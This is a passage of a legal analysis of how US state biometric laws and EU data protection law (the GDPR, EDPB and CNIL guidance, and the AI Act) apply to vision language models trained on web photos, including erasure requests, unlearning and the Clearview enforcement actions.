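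In Texas, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act amended the state's biometric law. Since January 2026, the law has exempted the use of biometric identifiers to develop and train AI systems, unless somebody uses or deploys a system to uniquely identify a specific individual. A developer could therefore lose the exemption if its VLM names strangers, but would keep it if the VLM only describes them. The amendment also provides that a photo's presence on the internet does not amount to consent unless the person shown made it public. Tansley's bowls club posted her photo, so its presence online would not count as her consent.

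California gives biometric data extra protection under its general privacy law, but individuals can sue only over data breaches. Swift (2026) reports in *Meta loss in US biometric privacy case in Ill. underscores facial-filter risks* that Meta tried to have California law applied to an Illinois suit over face filters in its Messenger apps, which would have ended the case. Judge Rosenstengel refused in February 2026 because doing so would have severely weakened Illinois's protections. Meta had switched the filters off in Illinois and Texas in 2022, but a company can't as easily remove one state's residents from a model it has already trained.

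## What does European data protection law require?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, so it applies much earlier than Illinois law, which applies only once somebody has scanned a face. If Moira Tansley lived in Ireland, a developer would need a legal basis just to download her photo from the bowls club's website.

### What counts as biometric data

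Article 4(1) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The club's captioned photo qualifies because it names Tansley. The picture taken on the train qualifies too, because anyone who knows her could identify her from it.

Article 4(14) defines a narrower category, biometric data. Such data must result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and must allow or confirm their unique identification. Recital 51, part of the law's preamble, explains that a photograph counts as biometric data only when it is processed by technical means that allow unique identification. Tansley's photo is therefore ordinary personal data, while a face template made from it is biometric data.

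Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone, with a few exceptions. One is explicit consent, which Tansley hasn't given. Another covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, but the club, not Tansley, posted her photo.

A VLM's image encoder produces vectors that may well allow identification, since Sony and colleagues matched faces using only such vectors. But if the model computes them to describe a green coat, the purpose isn't to identify anyone, so Article 9's restriction on processing biometric data to identify people probably doesn't apply. It probably does apply if a user asks "Who is this?" and the model tries to answer. Refusing to identify people may therefore help a developer more in Europe than in Illinois, where the law may apply whenever a face scan could identify someone, even if it isn't used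 that way.

Someone who uploads a photo to a vision language model may be exempt from the GDPR, because it doesn't cover purely personal or household activities. The exemption doesn't extend to the company that processes the photo.

### Collecting her photo

Developers who scrape the web usually rely on a legal basis called legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, sets out three conditions for using it in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The developer must have a legitimate interest, must need the personal data to pursue it, and must not override the interests and rights of the people concerned. The public consultation on the draft closed on 30 October.

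Developers may have to justify training on unblurred faces. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), processing personal data is unnecessary if a developer could achieve the same purpose without it. In the DataComp experiments, blurring faces barely affected the models' general performance, so a regulator could ask why a developer hadn't blurred them. A developer whose model describes people to blind users would have a stronger case for leaving faces unblurred.

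Regulators weighing the developer's interests against Tansley's would consider whether she could reasonably have expected this use of her photo and whether she knew it was online. The opinion suggests safeguards such as an opt-out list, or a delay between collecting data and training on it so that people have time to object. Neither would help Tansley unless she had heard of the developer.

Article 9 also protects data about health and religion, which photos can reveal. A developer that scrapes billions of images can't avoid collecting some of this data. The EDPB's draft suggests that a 2019 ruling on search engines, *GC and Others*, may help the developer if the collection is incidental and the developer has taken steps to prevent it and to stop the data from spreading.

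### Does the model itself contain personal data?

If the model's weights contain Tansley's personal data, she can ask the developer to erase it from the model as well as from the training set. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), makes the best-known argument that weights don't contain personal data.

The paper explains that a language model splits text into tokens, which are often smaller than words. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns only how likely each fragment is to follow others. The EU Court of Justice has treated identifiers such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which point to a particular person or their property, as personal data. The Hamburg authority argues that token fragments and the relationships between them do not point to anyone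 in this way.

The authority also argues that extracting training data from a model takes expertise, money and access to the original data to check the results. Under the court's case law, a person isn't identifiable if identifying them would take disproportionate effort or break the law. The authority concludes that people have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. On this view, a company could also lawfully use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully.

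The argument is weaker for VLMs, which the paper doesn't discuss. If a model responds to a new photo of Tansley with her name, it has linked a particular face to a name, much as an identifier would. Getting the name might take only a photo and a question, and Tansley wouldn't need the training data to know it was right. The authority is right that a model can produce true information by chance, but chance can't explain how Webster and Furon's best model picked thousands of correct names from a list of about a million.

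Other German authorities have taken a different view. The federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said that AI models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics because simple prompts could retrieve them. The case concerned copyright, but the court rejected a similar argument that a model stores only statistical patterns.

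### The EDPB's test

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) answered a request from the Irish data protection authority to settle whether models trained on personal data are anonymous. It decided that only some are, so regulators have to judge each case. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it.

For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood of extracting a person's data directly from it must be "insignificant" for everyone in the training data, and so must the likelihood of obtaining that data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. The opinion doesn't give a number for "insignificant".

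A model designed to provide personal data from its training set can't be anonymous. If a developer intends its VLM to name public figures, such as presidents, the model therefore arguably falls under the GDPR even if it has learned nothing about private individuals.

The opinion also makes it hard to rely on refusals, because it notes that measures aimed at a model's outputs may make personal data harder to obtain through queries but no harder to extract from the weights. An open model that refuses to name Tansley could therefore still contain her personal data. Regulators may expect stronger evidence for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a company's employees can use.

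*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), from France's data protection authority, the CNIL, turns this into a practical procedure. It lists signs that a model may have memorised personal data, including names and facial photographs in the training data, duplicates, unusual records, training without differential privacy, and published attacks on similar models. Webster and Furon's work would count as such an attack, so the developer of a VLM trained on captioned web photos would almost certainly have to test its model.

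The tests include membership inference and attempts to reconstruct training data. A model that passes one test may still fail another. The CNIL and other French bodies are developing an auditing tool, according to the CNIL's *PANAME* (2025).

Under the CNIL's approach, a hosted service may fall outside the GDPR's rules on stored data even if its model does not. The developer would have to prevent users from accessing the model's weights and show, by attacking its own service, that users were very unlikely to extract anyone's data through it. If someone later extracted such data, the developer might have to report a data breach within 72 hours, and the CNIL could require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

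### Personal data for one company but not another

A later ruling complicates the EDPB's test. In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*). The same data can be personal for a company able to identify the people and anonymous for one that isn't.

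The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also still a draft, adopt this approach. The ruling wasn't about AI models, but the same reasoning could apply to them. A model's weights might be personal data for a developer that has kept its captions and can run any test it likes on the weights, but not for a shop that uses the model only to sort pictures of shoes.

This could leave Tansley with fewer companies to complain to. But if a developer published the weights, they would be available to people who have her photo and a list of the school's staff, so the developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could reasonably identify her.

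### What would satisfy an erasure request?

Article 17 lets people demand that a company erase their data in certain situations, for example if it processed the data unlawfully or no longer needs it. Article 21 also lets them object, for reasons relating to their own situation, to processing based on legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue, and if the objection succeeds, they can demand erasure too.

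Suppose Tansley asks a developer to erase her personal data. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) treats the training data and the model separately, and recommends that the developer tell her which of the two its response covers. The table shows what each response would cover.

| Response | What it changes | Would it be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the photo and caption | The training data | Not if the model has also stored her data |
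| Filter outputs | What users of the service receive | Possibly, if retraining is disproportionate and the filter is hard to get around |
| Unlearning | The weights, to an uncertain extent | Possibly, if the developer can show that it works |
| Retrain without her data | The weights | Yes, for the new model |

The developer may not be able to find the data of someone who makes a request. It doesn't have to keep unblurred faces just so that people can exercise their rights, but it must let the person supply extra information, such as a photo. It can use this information only to handle the request, and can ask for proof that the data is theirs only if it has reasonable doubts. The CNIL recommends that developers query the model with carefully chosen prompts to find out what it has stored.

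If an assistant found Tansley's name through a web search, she would need to contact whoever runs the search tool or the website instead.

The CNIL considers retraining the model the most effective response to a request, and allows developers to handle many requests in one round of retraining. Developers normally have a month to respond, or up to three months for complex cases, and can use filters until the retrained model is ready. They should then give users the new version and encourage them to delete the old one.

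A developer can sometimes refuse to retrain a model because of the cost. In one of the CNIL's examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a language model that correctly describes their public role. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In another example, a model outputs the amount an insurer paid to settle someone's claim, and the developer must offer a solution. Tansley's case is closer to the second example because she has no public role and a stranger could use her name to find her.

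The CNIL prefers general filters that remove personal data over a blacklist of people who have objected, because an attacker might use a blacklist to work out who is on it. A general filter would protect Tansley without her having to ask, but it would have to let through names that users legitimately want, such as those in a caption they have asked the model to read.

Regulators are more cautious about unlearning. The 2024 opinion mentions it as one way to deal with complaints about memorised data, and the CNIL describes it as a promising area of research. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) observes that the EDPB concedes in its draft on scraping that models can't easily unlearn what they have learned. The CNIL warns developers that if the technology improves, they may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

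Regulators can fine a developer that unlawfully trained a model on personal data. They can also order it to delete part of the training data or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model. They have to consider whether such an order is proportionate, and one photo of Tansley would hardly justify deleting an entire model.

### Complaints about chatbots

Cases about chatbots give some idea of what regulators accept in practice. Italy's authority halted ChatGPT in March 2023 and let it return a month later, after OpenAI allowed people to object to the use of their data for training and to ask for false statements to be erased. OpenAI said at the time that it had no technical means of correcting such statements. The authority didn't require a test of what remained in the model's weights before the service returned.

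In April 2024, the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for noyb's founder, Max Schrems. *Generative AI and data protection* reports that OpenAI neither corrected the error nor answered a request for information about the data it held. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block answers about Schrems only by blocking all of them, including the true ones.

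The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a private individual. Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his sons. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the right number of children. ChatGPT stopped repeating it after OpenAI added web search. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fix the model.

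Blocking a name also affects everyone else who has it. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had falsely described as a convicted criminal.

### Clearview and the ban on face scraping

European regulators have been much stricter with Clearview AI, which scraped billions of photos for its face search engine. Four EU authorities have fined it.

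| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, and €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more if violations continued |

Austria's authority also found Clearview's processing unlawful in 2023, but didn't fine it. The UK's regulator fined the company £7.5 million under the UK's own version of the GDPR. A tribunal overturned that fine in 2023, but a higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that the regulator did have jurisdiction. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that the GDPR applies to it, so regulators have had trouble enforcing their decisions.

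In 2021, Hamburg's data protection authority told Clearview to delete the face template of a local man who had complained. This is consistent with the authority's later paper on language models, because a face template's only purpose is to identify one person. A stored association between a face and a name falls somewhere between a face template and a fragment of text.

These decisions don't apply directly to VLM developers. Clearview built its database to identify people, which clearly brings it under Article 9, while most VLM developers collect photos for other reasons and instruct their models not to name strangers.

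Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on it that month, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*.

The ban probably doesn't cover ordinary VLM training. The guidelines exclude collections of faces used to train or test a model if nobody identifies the people in them, and a VLM's weights aren't a database that users can search for a matching photo. However, many of the training photos have names in their captions. If a developer used an encoder to index those photos by face so that users could look people up, the result would be much the same as Clearview's database. An agent that collected portraits from thousands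 of staff pages for the same purpose could also break the ban, but comparing one photo with Holmbeck Primary's staff page probably wouldn't.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have written a version of the *EDPS v SRB* approach into the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for an organisation that had no reasonable means of identifying the person. Another would have confirmed that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI.

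A third proposal concerns sensitive data that ends up in a model by accident. A developer that found such data would have to remove it or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from other people. This would make filtering a lawful substitute for removal, much as the CNIL already allows.

More than 130 civil society groups and unions have called the package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*). On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed a position that keeps the current definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). This position would still make AI training easier, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, criticises it for opening up personal data to developers. Members of the European Parliament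 have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking*, by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The GDPR stays as it is until the Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

### One identifiable person or an average score

A developer that wanted to prove it had erased Tansley couldn't rely on most unlearning benchmarks, because they report an average over many people. The EDPB's test is about whether anyone in the training data is still identifiable. If $p_i$ is the chance that somebody using reasonable means could obtain person $i$'s data, a benchmark reports something like the average on the left, while the legal test depends on the maximum on the right:

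$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i \qquad\qquad \max_i\, p_i.$$

Suppose a developer removes 20 people from a model, and the chance of identification afterwards is zero for 19 of them and 60% for Tansley. The average is 3%, which would be a great success on most benchmarks, but Tansley is still identifiable.

The choice of questions matters just as much. A model that gets Tansley's name, address and age wrong but her job right has given only one correct answer out of four, yet that answer is enough to find her. Tests that try to identify a person in several ways, as Sun and colleagues' do, come closer to what the law requires, but they don't include the staff list that the man could download in a minute.

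Benchmarks usually count a wrong name as forgetting, but under the GDPR it can be inaccurate personal data about the person named. If a model trained to forget a woman in Holmbeck responds to her photo with the name of another woman there, the developer may have resolved the first woman's complaint but given the second woman grounds to complain.
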